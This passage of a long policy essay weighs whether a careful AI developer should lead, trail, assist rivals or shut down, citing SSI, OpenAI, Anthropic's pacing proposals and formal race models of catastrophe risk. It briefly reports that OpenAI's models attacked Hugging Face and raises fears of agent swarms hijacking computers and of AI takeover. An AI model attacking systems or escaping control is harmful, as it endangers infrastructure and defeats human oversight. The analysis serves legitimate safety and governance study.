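A developer that falls behind might also keep its researchers and computing power and wait for a chance to retake the lead. That chance could come if the leader stumbles or if a new technique makes the leader's advantage less important. This strategy accepts that influence requires leading and treats second place as temporary. It is also the most expensive of the six options. Anthropic regained the top public score in June 2026, but its revenue was growing fast the whole time.

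Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is trying to reach the front of the field without revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. SSI has never led, but it tests how long a developer can keep a team and a large computer without selling anything. It announced that it would have one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that its business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SSI therefore seems as eager to lead as OpenAI or Anthropic.

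Investors have funded SSI generously. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported in July that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. It had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia invested a further sum that month. Neither company disclosed the amount, but press reports put it at about $5 billion. NVIDIA (2026) said the partnership would increase SSI's computing power tenfold and that it had invested after "rare access" to SSI's research. Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use, so its enthusiasm is only modest evidence that the research is good, and weaker evidence that it is safe.

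SSI's insulation from commercial pressure may be weakening. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published in late August, put SSI's staff at more than 50 and said some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. One investor said the first model would appear within days, but SSI seems not to have released one by early December. Sutskever had already softened the original plan in a November 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said that even in the "straight shot" scenario, "you would still do a gradual release".

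So far SSI has probably had almost no effect on catastrophic risk. Competitors can't use its methods because it keeps them secret, and without customers it can't show that any precaution is affordable. Its value depends almost entirely on reaching the frontier and then behaving better than the companies already there. If it gets there and behaves much as they do, it will have added another competitor. Few developers could raise money the same way, since investors were backing one very famous researcher. Even the $7 billion is less than half of what Anthropic spent on operations in one quarter.

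Waiting also becomes less attractive if recursive self-improvement increases the leader's advantage. A company could then keep its staff together for years and find the gap had grown too large to close.

### Joining or assisting the leader: OpenAI's promise

A developer that cannot win could instead help the leader. If OpenAI carried out its stop-and-assist promise, the leader would gain staff and computing power and lose its closest competitor. If the leader was two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else, OpenAI's exit would increase the time it could spend on safety without losing its position from two months to up to eight. If a third company was only ten weeks behind, the leader would gain only about two weeks.

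The helper needs something worth giving, and the leader has to accept it and be careful enough to use the extra time well. A developer that has lost the lead can easily meet the first requirement while it still has researchers and data centers. Helping a reckless leader could simply make it faster, which is why OpenAI limited its promise to "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects. The promise therefore does not apply when the leader is reckless, which is the most dangerous case. Competition authorities might also object if two of the largest AI companies agreed to stop competing.

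OpenAI does not appear to have ever applied its promise to step aside. It repeated the commitment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* and cited it as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, and takes this to mean that OpenAI has dropped the commitment. That may be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so the company had not clearly withdrawn it.

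The new principles include a vaguer version of the old promise. OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious safety problems before going further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for sharing the technology widely so that no one holds a "ring of power". That is hard to reconcile with stop-and-assist, which would concentrate talent and computing power in a single project.

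People seem to move between AI companies more readily than companies combine. SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it. Meta then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive at the time. A larger company can get some of a careful developer's talent this way without taking on any of its commitments.

### What each route requires

| Route | What it requires | What survives losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
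| Publishing methods | Research money, credibility, models similar to the leader's, a competitor with a reason to use the method | Money and credibility for a while; similarity fades as the lag grows |
| Showing that a precaution is affordable | Profitable sales, verifiable costs, a willing government | Nearly everything, unless the precaution caused the lag |
| Training people | Good salaries, attractive work, employers who give them authority | Salaries; the appeal of the work probably declines |
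| Supplying defensive tools | Money, customers, tools that can cope with the leader's models | Money and customers; capability is enough for some tools and not for others |
| Returning to the front | Very large funds, researchers, computing power | Little for long, without high revenue or unusually patient investors |
| Assisting the leader | Staff or computing power worth having, a careful leader that accepts | The resources, until the developer shrinks too far |

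Money appears in nearly every row, and a company can still earn it after falling behind. A lagging developer most directly loses access to models near the frontier, but only some of the routes depend on them. Even when it led, the developer never fully controlled whether anyone accepted what it offered.

LawZero and SSI are rather poor examples of the full case, because LawZero has no profitable sales to show a legislature and SSI shares almost nothing. The case is strongest for a company like Anthropic in 2025, with many customers, published research and models a few months behind the best, because such a company could have attempted all six.

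### Whether leaders will accept what is offered

The obvious objection is that a leading developer can leave a safety paper unread, hire a careful researcher and overrule her, or decline to install a monitor. On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced an alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to build and share open-source AI safety tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the members, as 余 points out. Their absence is weak evidence that leaders ignore such work, since all three have their own safety tools and may have disliked the terms or the other members. But it shows that making tools freely available is not enough to get the leading developers to sign up.

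Defenders of influence from behind can reply that a leading company will adopt a safety method without any goodwill if the method is cheap enough. Suppose a safeguard would save the leader $50 million a year in fraud, outages and lost customers, but costs $300 million to develop and $20 million a year to run. A company that looks only a few years ahead won't develop it. Once somebody else has developed and published it, even a company with no interest in safety would gain $30 million a year by using it. Encryption spread across the internet partly because it became cheap enough to adopt in this way, and AI companies have already taken up some of each other's safety practices.

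This seems right for safeguards that also make a product more reliable. It is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A leader that counts only its own savings will undervalue a safeguard against such harm, so it will adopt one out of self-interest only if the safeguard is extremely cheap. Research cannot make every precaution that cheap. For example, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives up the revenue from it.

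However, research can sometimes shorten the delays that safety requires. The leader in the earlier example had a six-week lead and a safety test that took two months. If a lagging developer publishes an equally effective version that takes four weeks, the leader can run it and still be ahead, so it would need only a mild preference for safety to do so.

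## The case that neither survival nor leadership lowers the risk

A shorter safety test helps only if the leading company runs it, and a company's lead doesn't help unless that company stays careful. Some critics conclude that a careful developer's place in the race is the wrong thing to argue about. Some of them want such a company to leave the race, while others think only a rule for all developers would lower the risk much, whoever leads. Many people hold both views.

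### Closing on purpose

Michael Dickens's essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* (Effective Altruism Forum, June 2026) calls for one of the leading AI companies, no matter which, to close and tell the world why. The company would announce that powerful AI could cause human extinction, that it does not know how to make the technology safe, and that it does not want to be responsible for the result.

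Dickens thinks the usual objection to a shutdown, that somebody else would build the same systems anyway, ignores how people would react. Giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of the danger would be much more expensive evidence of sincerity than an essay or a petition. Governments might pay attention, and other companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did would learn that one rival meant it. Asked whether sane regulation would follow directly, he answers "Probably not". He claims only that a shutdown has better odds than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

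That comparison depends on a low estimate of what the research achieves. Dickens believes that AI companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, so losing it would be an acceptable price. He gives no figure and hardly defends the estimate. For people who value the research more, he suggests that a company stop building new models and spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September 2026 was roughly 700 times the public money LawZero has received, so this could pay for safety work on a scale nobody has tried. (Suppliers with minimum-payment contracts would probably claim a good deal of it first.)

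Dickens also argues that many kinds of safety research do not need frontier models, and that a company that had stopped building them could study existing models or negotiate access to its competitors' latest ones. He adds that safety-minded companies treat alignment as an engineering problem, although engineering cannot solve critical parts of it.

Amodei, arguing for a slower pace, gives him some unintended support by calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If so, a company could do useful research for some years without training anything more capable. It would have more trouble studying failures that appear only in stronger systems, because it would depend on competitors' goodwill for access to those systems.

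A more hostile view is that safety research inside an AI company can do harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic people who then work on capabilities. This seems right about some research, but it is more a reason to choose projects carefully than to do none.

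Several people who replied to *A frontier AI company should shut down* preferred milder versions of the proposal. A company could stop training bigger models and keep selling the ones it has. Or it could devote all its research to making its current models reliable, hard to misuse and well understood. In either case, a leading company would deliberately give up its lead but stay in business. Its income would shrink as competitors' models improved, but probably not at once.

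### Who would inherit the customers and staff

The main reply to Dickens is that if a company closed, its customers, employees and technology would go elsewhere. One commenter imagined a rival's chief executive announcing the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, that his own company had a new technique for building it safely, and that investors should hurry to put money in. Another expected the US government to demand the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), chips and research, since AI has obvious military uses.

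Some commenters pointed to OpenAI as a case where this had already happened. Its board fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within a week, after Microsoft had prepared to hire the staff. The episode is a rather weak precedent for a shutdown, because the board removed a chief executive and made no public case that the company should close. But it shows how little directors can do when the staff and the main supplier of computing power want to carry on. Anthropic's founders have much firmer control of their company's votes, though they could not stop employees from leaving.

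Some employees might refuse to do the same work elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's resignation post and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If enough senior researchers with such views stopped improving models, the field might slow noticeably even though customers had only switched suppliers.

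In the illustrative figures from earlier sections, closing the careful company raises the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to the rival's 15%. If a common rule would cut the risk to 3%, and no rule is coming otherwise, the shutdown lowers the overall risk only if it has more than about a 42% chance of producing the rule. If the careful company is only slightly safer than its rival, with a risk of its own of 12% instead of 5%, the shutdown needs only a little more than a one-in-eight chance.

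So Dickens's proposal looks bad to someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer than OpenAI, but fairly reasonable to someone who sees little difference between them. Coxon, who worked at both, wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." The calculation doesn't consider that the race might ease when a competitor leaves, an effect that formal models of AI races address.

A company that closes also loses its influence. It can make one announcement that draws wide attention, but afterward it has no models to show legislators and no place in negotiations among developers. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that evening. The former head of a closed company probably would not have had the same response.

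Dickens reasonably asks people who would shut down a company later but not now under what conditions they would do it, and how anyone would know that the company would follow through. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. That condition depends on what Anthropic believes, and it includes no test result or incident that would change the company's mind.

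### Whether the frontier has room for anyone but profit-maximizers

Dickens assumes that a careful company could choose to stop. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) presents an argument that frontier companies have very little choice. Even a developer that cares mainly about safety wants to be at the frontier, and staying there takes enormous computing power. The corporations and investors who pay for it have to justify the expense, and they will not spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor instead. The developer therefore has to act as though profit came first, whatever its founders want.

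On this view, outsiders should expect a company to drop its safety policy once the policy becomes inconvenient, and should treat its work on regulation as ordinary corporate lobbying. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months after the essay appeared, which is some evidence for the essay's view.

Other evidence counts against the strong version. Anthropic refused the federal government's terms and lost the business. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic at a modest delay. A believer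 in the profit-maximizer argument could answer that the delay hurt Anthropic so little that it was good publicity. A delay that let OpenAI take a clear lead would be a harder test.

Frontier AI developers seem to have room for some costly precautions, but less room as the cost rises. A company with large revenue and founders who control the votes has more room than one that depends on a single backer. This is still a problem for catastrophic risk, because the precautions that matter most may be the most expensive.

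The argument does not imply that careful companies should close. The 2024 essay makes an exception for technical safety research, which survives commercial pressure because it often improves the product. The argument implies that outsiders should rely on law for everything else. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* similarly argues that companies seek returns for shareholders "up to the limits set by law" and put profit first whenever it conflicts with their own principles. The columnist sees this as how capitalism works rather than something to regret, and so considers the legal limits very important.

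### Raising the minimum for everyone

In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argues for minimum safety practices, since pressure to be safer does not ensure that everyone acts safely. He accepts that competition sometimes makes AI safer. If customers complain that a model is unreliable and one company finds a fix, its competitors hurry to find one too. But even the standard example of a race to the top was slow, with Meta publishing a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

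One careless developer could be enough for a catastrophe. If four of five frontier companies adopt a safeguard against helping terrorists make a pathogen, a terrorist can still use the fifth company's model. The companies are much more cautious on average, but the danger may have hardly changed. Influencing most competitors therefore reduces risk less than one might expect, at least for risks of this kind.

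By July 2026 many people inside the companies had reached a similar conclusion. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research. They said that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

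This is a request for the means to slow down, without calling for anyone to use them yet. The modest wording probably helped attract so many signatures. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Some of the signatories may be in an easier situation, which game theorists call an assurance game. A company that fears a catastrophe enough would rather slow down if its competitors do too, and it races only because it cannot be sure they will. Reliable evidence that everyone else is slowing could be enough to make such companies slow down. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would cheat even if it trusted its competitors, so only penalties would hold it back. Since outsiders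 cannot tell which kind a company is, a common rule needs both inspection and penalties.

### Amodei's three steps

Two things persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. And OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

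His September essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
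3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with matters in everyone's interest. Nolan gives the example of a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and has since started working with them. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control; it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

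In November, Anthropic's chief executive turned the plan into principles for legislation. They include a power for government to block dangerous models, even internal ones, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own 14-day wait illustrates the third position, because it is what the company is prepared to do by itself, while its chief executive thinks two or three months would be right for everybody.

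Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He also doubts that the evaluators will stay independent, because someone who does the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

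This objection is strong against the voluntary version of the first step but weaker against the legislation, since Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. He says any federal bill should mostly leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes both positions with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

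Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause among companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can easily end up serving themselves. A limit set by government avoids much of this difficulty.

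Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that, in the days after the September essay, President Trump indicated he was not interested and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Both governments shifted slightly within weeks. The White House agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his evaluators.

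### Why the AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks they are far from enough. The main reason, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. If American companies slow down for longer than their lead lasts, Chinese developers overtake them.

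Z.ai was about seven months behind in June 2026, which suggests that this limit is tight. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, could lengthen the lead, but they would have to lengthen it a great deal.

Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei suggests, a domestic rule combined with export controls might provide barely enough time. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research. Nobody has good evidence on how long the work will take. However, overestimating the time needed is a less harmful mistake than underestimating it, at least if the catastrophe is extinction, which favors planning on the pessimistic view.

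The group itself estimates that the moderate measures would achieve little. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, while Anthropic's training delay alone would do far less. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure that would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities. They estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year, which they consider "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

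The cap would not necessarily make companies poorer. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that had used 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers would instead use 19% for research and 51% for customers. The cap would let companies earn more from their existing models while building new ones more slowly, as long as their competitors were under the same rule.

The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

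In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues describe a deal they hope for, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. Each side could destroy the other's computing power, which gives both a reason to keep to the agreement. A careful developer would not need to lead in such a world, because leading would no longer give anyone much control.

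*AI 2040* rejects the strategy of helping the best available company win, because the chance of extinction or dictatorship is too high. It argues that the winner probably won't have much of a lead, and probably won't slow down voluntarily if it does. It also suggests that the heads of the leading companies may see themselves as the lesser evil. But the paper recommends a plan without predicting that governments will follow it. If they don't, the risk will again depend partly on which companies are at the frontier.

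### What a common rule needs from companies

Creating rules also takes several steps. Leicht and Singer say that the industry first has to agree on whether "paced" development means a limit on capabilities, on computing power, or on how companies divide resources between selling current models and building new ones. Then it needs a way to check compliance, and the science of verification is still young. After that, a government has to turn the agreement into law, because a single major developer that refuses to join would leave "almost as much risk".

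Companies can do some of this work before any law exists. Larsen and Dean want them to log every computing job, classify it by purpose, and publish totals that an independent auditor has verified. Larsen and Dean argue that legislators can write a workable rule faster if companies have already built and tested such a system. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented when he signed the employees' statement that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

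The best reply to the claim that no individual company matters is that a company must stay in business to show legislators that compliance is possible. It does not always have to be a leader to do this. A developer a year behind could demonstrate that logging and auditing work, because its data centers raise much the same problems as the leader's.

A careful developer that no longer leads could not so easily demonstrate that a 60-day waiting period is bearable, since the burden of waiting depends on how close the competition is and how much the new model would have sped up research. Only a company at or near the frontier bears the full burden. Amodei himself says that a race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that the influence gained by leading justifies the acceleration. He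 argues that by leading, Anthropic draws its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that it could still set an example from second or joint first place.

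## What one developer's restraint does to total risk

If Anthropic settled for second place, the world would still face the risk from OpenAI's systems, Google's and any others near the frontier, plus whatever risk Anthropic's own systems still carried. Whether total risk rose or fell would depend on how these risks combine and on what the other developers did next.

### How separate risks combine

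In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Some depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, so each household that burns less coal makes a town's air a little cleaner. Others depend on the weakest link. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land, so the lowest stretch determines whether everybody floods. For a third kind, only the best shot counts, as when several gunners fire at an incoming missile and a single hit saves the city.

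Safety from an AI catastrophe could behave in any of these ways. In an invented example, three developers are equally close to building a dangerous system. The careful one has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other two have a 10% chance each. Then the careful developer drops back, so its systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, while the others carry on exactly as before.

| How the risks combine | Total risk if the careful developer keeps up | Total risk if it drops back |
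|---|---|---|
| Every developer adds an independent risk | 20.6% | 19% |
| Only the first to arrive matters | 7.3% | 10% |
| The least careful developer sets the level | 10% | 10% |

If each of the three developers adds an independent risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 79.4%, which leaves a risk of 20.6%. Without the careful developer, the chance is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, and the risk falls to 19%. The world is slightly safer if the careful developer holds back, because even a very careful developer adds some risk. This gain would disappear if the other two became a little more careless and their risks rose from 10% to just 10.9% each.

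Total risk might depend only on who builds the first very powerful system, if that system either escapes control for good or is safe and strong enough to protect everyone from later ones. In the example, each developer is equally likely to be first, so the total risk is the average of the three developers' risks, 7.3%. If the careful developer drops back, one of the others is certain to be first and the risk rises to 10%. Most arguments for leading assume something like this. It matches none of Hirshleifer's cases, because the total depends on the fastest developer's conduct, however careful or careless that developer is.

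If total risk depends only on the least careful developer, as when a terrorist looks for the most permissive model, the risk is 10% regardless of the careful developer's position in the field.

The best-shot case is harder to quantify. If one developer found a dependable way to control very capable AI and everyone else copied it, the careless developers would become much safer too. Dropping back would then do harm only if it stopped the careful developer from finding the method. That depends partly on whether safety research needs frontier models, which is disputed.

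Real dangers are probably a mixture of these cases. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without any other company doing anything wrong, so the risk of such accidents seems to grow with each company that runs similar tests. The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and may all miss the same flaw. The more the risks overlap, the closer the total comes to 10%, and the less the careful developer reduces it by holding back. A takeover by the first superintelligent system is closer to the first-to-arrive case. One company's restraint could therefore reduce the danger from accidents while increasing the danger from a takeover.

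In the first-to-arrive case, the follower makes up for dropping back only if it lowers its competitors' risk from 10% to 7.3%, a cut of about 27%. The required cut is smaller if the careful developer was unlikely to arrive first anyway, falling to 8% if its chance was one in ten. A larger cut is needed if the developer could also have influenced its competitors while keeping up. For example, if it would have cut their risk by a tenth from the front, it has to cut it by a third from behind.

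### Gan's model of competitors' responses

These figures assume that the other developers don't react. In practice they might slow down because they have one fewer rival to fear, or speed up because the lead is easier to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out which is more likely when three profit-seeking developers compete.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Each also uses 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. If all three use 50% for capabilities, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

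A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. So a developer that slows down knows more when it reaches each level, but also spends more months exposed at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually lowers risk more than the extra exposure raises it. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

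Each developer tries to maximize its expected payoff, which is the product of three things:

*chance that no catastrophe happens × discount for arriving later × (value of the business + prize × chance of winning it)*

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses, but only one developer can win commercial leadership. Gan makes leadership worth three times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive at once.

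Suppose one developer is deciding whether to take an extra month. If every developer took the month, the industry's total hazard would fall by some amount V. (This is cumulative hazard, where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) A developer that waits alone lowers the total by a third of V, since it controls only a third of the hazard. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It therefore accepts the month only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least about 8.3%.

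Under a common rule, everyone waits together. Nobody's odds of the prize change, the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard, and the month is worth taking if V is only 0.25%. A developer acting alone thus demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the industry would if it decided jointly. In general, a developer accepts the month if

*V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The condition for a common rule is just V ≥ r.

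| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% each | 75% |
| One nearly stops and two respond | 0.06% and 35% each | 57% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% each | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% each | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% each | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% each | 81% |

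One developer's near-total restraint lowers the total risk by 18 percentage points. Most of the drop comes from largely eliminating that developer's own hazard, which would have reduced the total to about 61% even if its rivals had stayed at 50%. The rivals' slowdown from 50% to 35% accounts for only the last four points.

The gap between 57% and 6% is partly due to how drastic the common rule is. It stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and a government might not tolerate anything close to that. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would leave the risk at 47%, not so far below the 57% that one developer achieves by nearly stopping. But few companies would go that far. If a single developer cut its share to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, while the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

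### Whether rivals slow down or speed up

In Gan's model, when one developer holds back a little, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the business each keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is small. With three developers, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business, which is the value used in the main calculation. Modest restraint therefore produces almost no response there, and only drastic restraint makes the rivals slow down. With four developers, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times that business for modest restraint to slow the rivals.

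Adding developers makes each of them race harder, because each controls a smaller part of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two developers, each will accept a month's delay only if it improves safety by at least 5%. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three developers and 10.6% with four. This supports the view that a careful company does some harm just by competing. If one of three developers closes, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 11%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%.

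That result deserves some suspicion, because the main version of the model assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. With two developers, each therefore carries half of it, which gives each a stronger reason to be careful. It seems more natural to assume that a closing company takes its own hazard with it and leaves the others' unchanged. Gan's formula for that case implies that the two survivors would demand 7.5% from a month's delay, only slightly less than before. They would still slow down, but much less than in the main version, and the risk would fall mainly because there was one fewer dangerous developer.

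A similar offsetting effect limits how much trailing developers can reduce risk by publishing safety methods. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive for everyone, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But because the danger would be lower, developers would raise their capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. For larger improvements, racing undoes between a quarter and a third of the benefit. If that is roughly right, a follower that needs to cut its competitors' risk by 27% has to offer them methods that would cut it by 36% to 41% if they kept to their old speed.

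Forcing everyone to spend more on safety has the same drawback. With a quarter of all computing power devoted to it, developers race at the highest speed still open to them and the risk is 53.6%. (This is also why Gan expects little slowing from the voluntary White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed.)

All of the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan picked the sensitivity of the contest so that the three developers would choose to spend 50% on capabilities. The prize's large role therefore comes partly from assuming that they race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the racing is due less to the prize than to each developer ignoring most of the hazard it creates. The qualitative result, that one developer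 restrains the race much less than a rule for everyone does, seems more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers. A real developer that moved computing power from research to customers would earn more at first, so restraint would cost it less than the model suggests. That cost would rise if it later lost those customers to a competitor with better AI, as it might. The model also fixes each developer's safety effort. If developers could change it, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research, because the payoff places no value on serving customers. The most important omission for a careful developer is that the three developers differ only in speed, not in care. The model therefore can't show what the world loses when a careless developer overtakes a careful leader.

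### Where the other race models disagree

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and only the winner's choice determines whether a catastrophe follows. This is the first-to-arrive case, except that the teams choose their own risks. More teams and more hostility between them increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does better information about one another's capabilities, presumably because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

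In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a new developer adds to the total. But if Anthropic closed and its staff and chips went to competitors, the fixed pool would be the better description. Having fewer firms would then make the race safer even though no resources had left it, again assuming the firms are equally well-meaning. More developers are not always worse, however, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters by entering.

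A single firm's slowdown can have a much larger effect if the others react to it over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's systems get ahead of that knowledge. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

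Three outcomes are possible, depending on how great the danger is:

- **When the danger is low**, both firms race, and neither can be relied on to hold back.
- **When it is high**, racing forever stops making sense. The leader gains by pausing for a while even against a rival that never pauses.
- **In between**, racing and pacing can both last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

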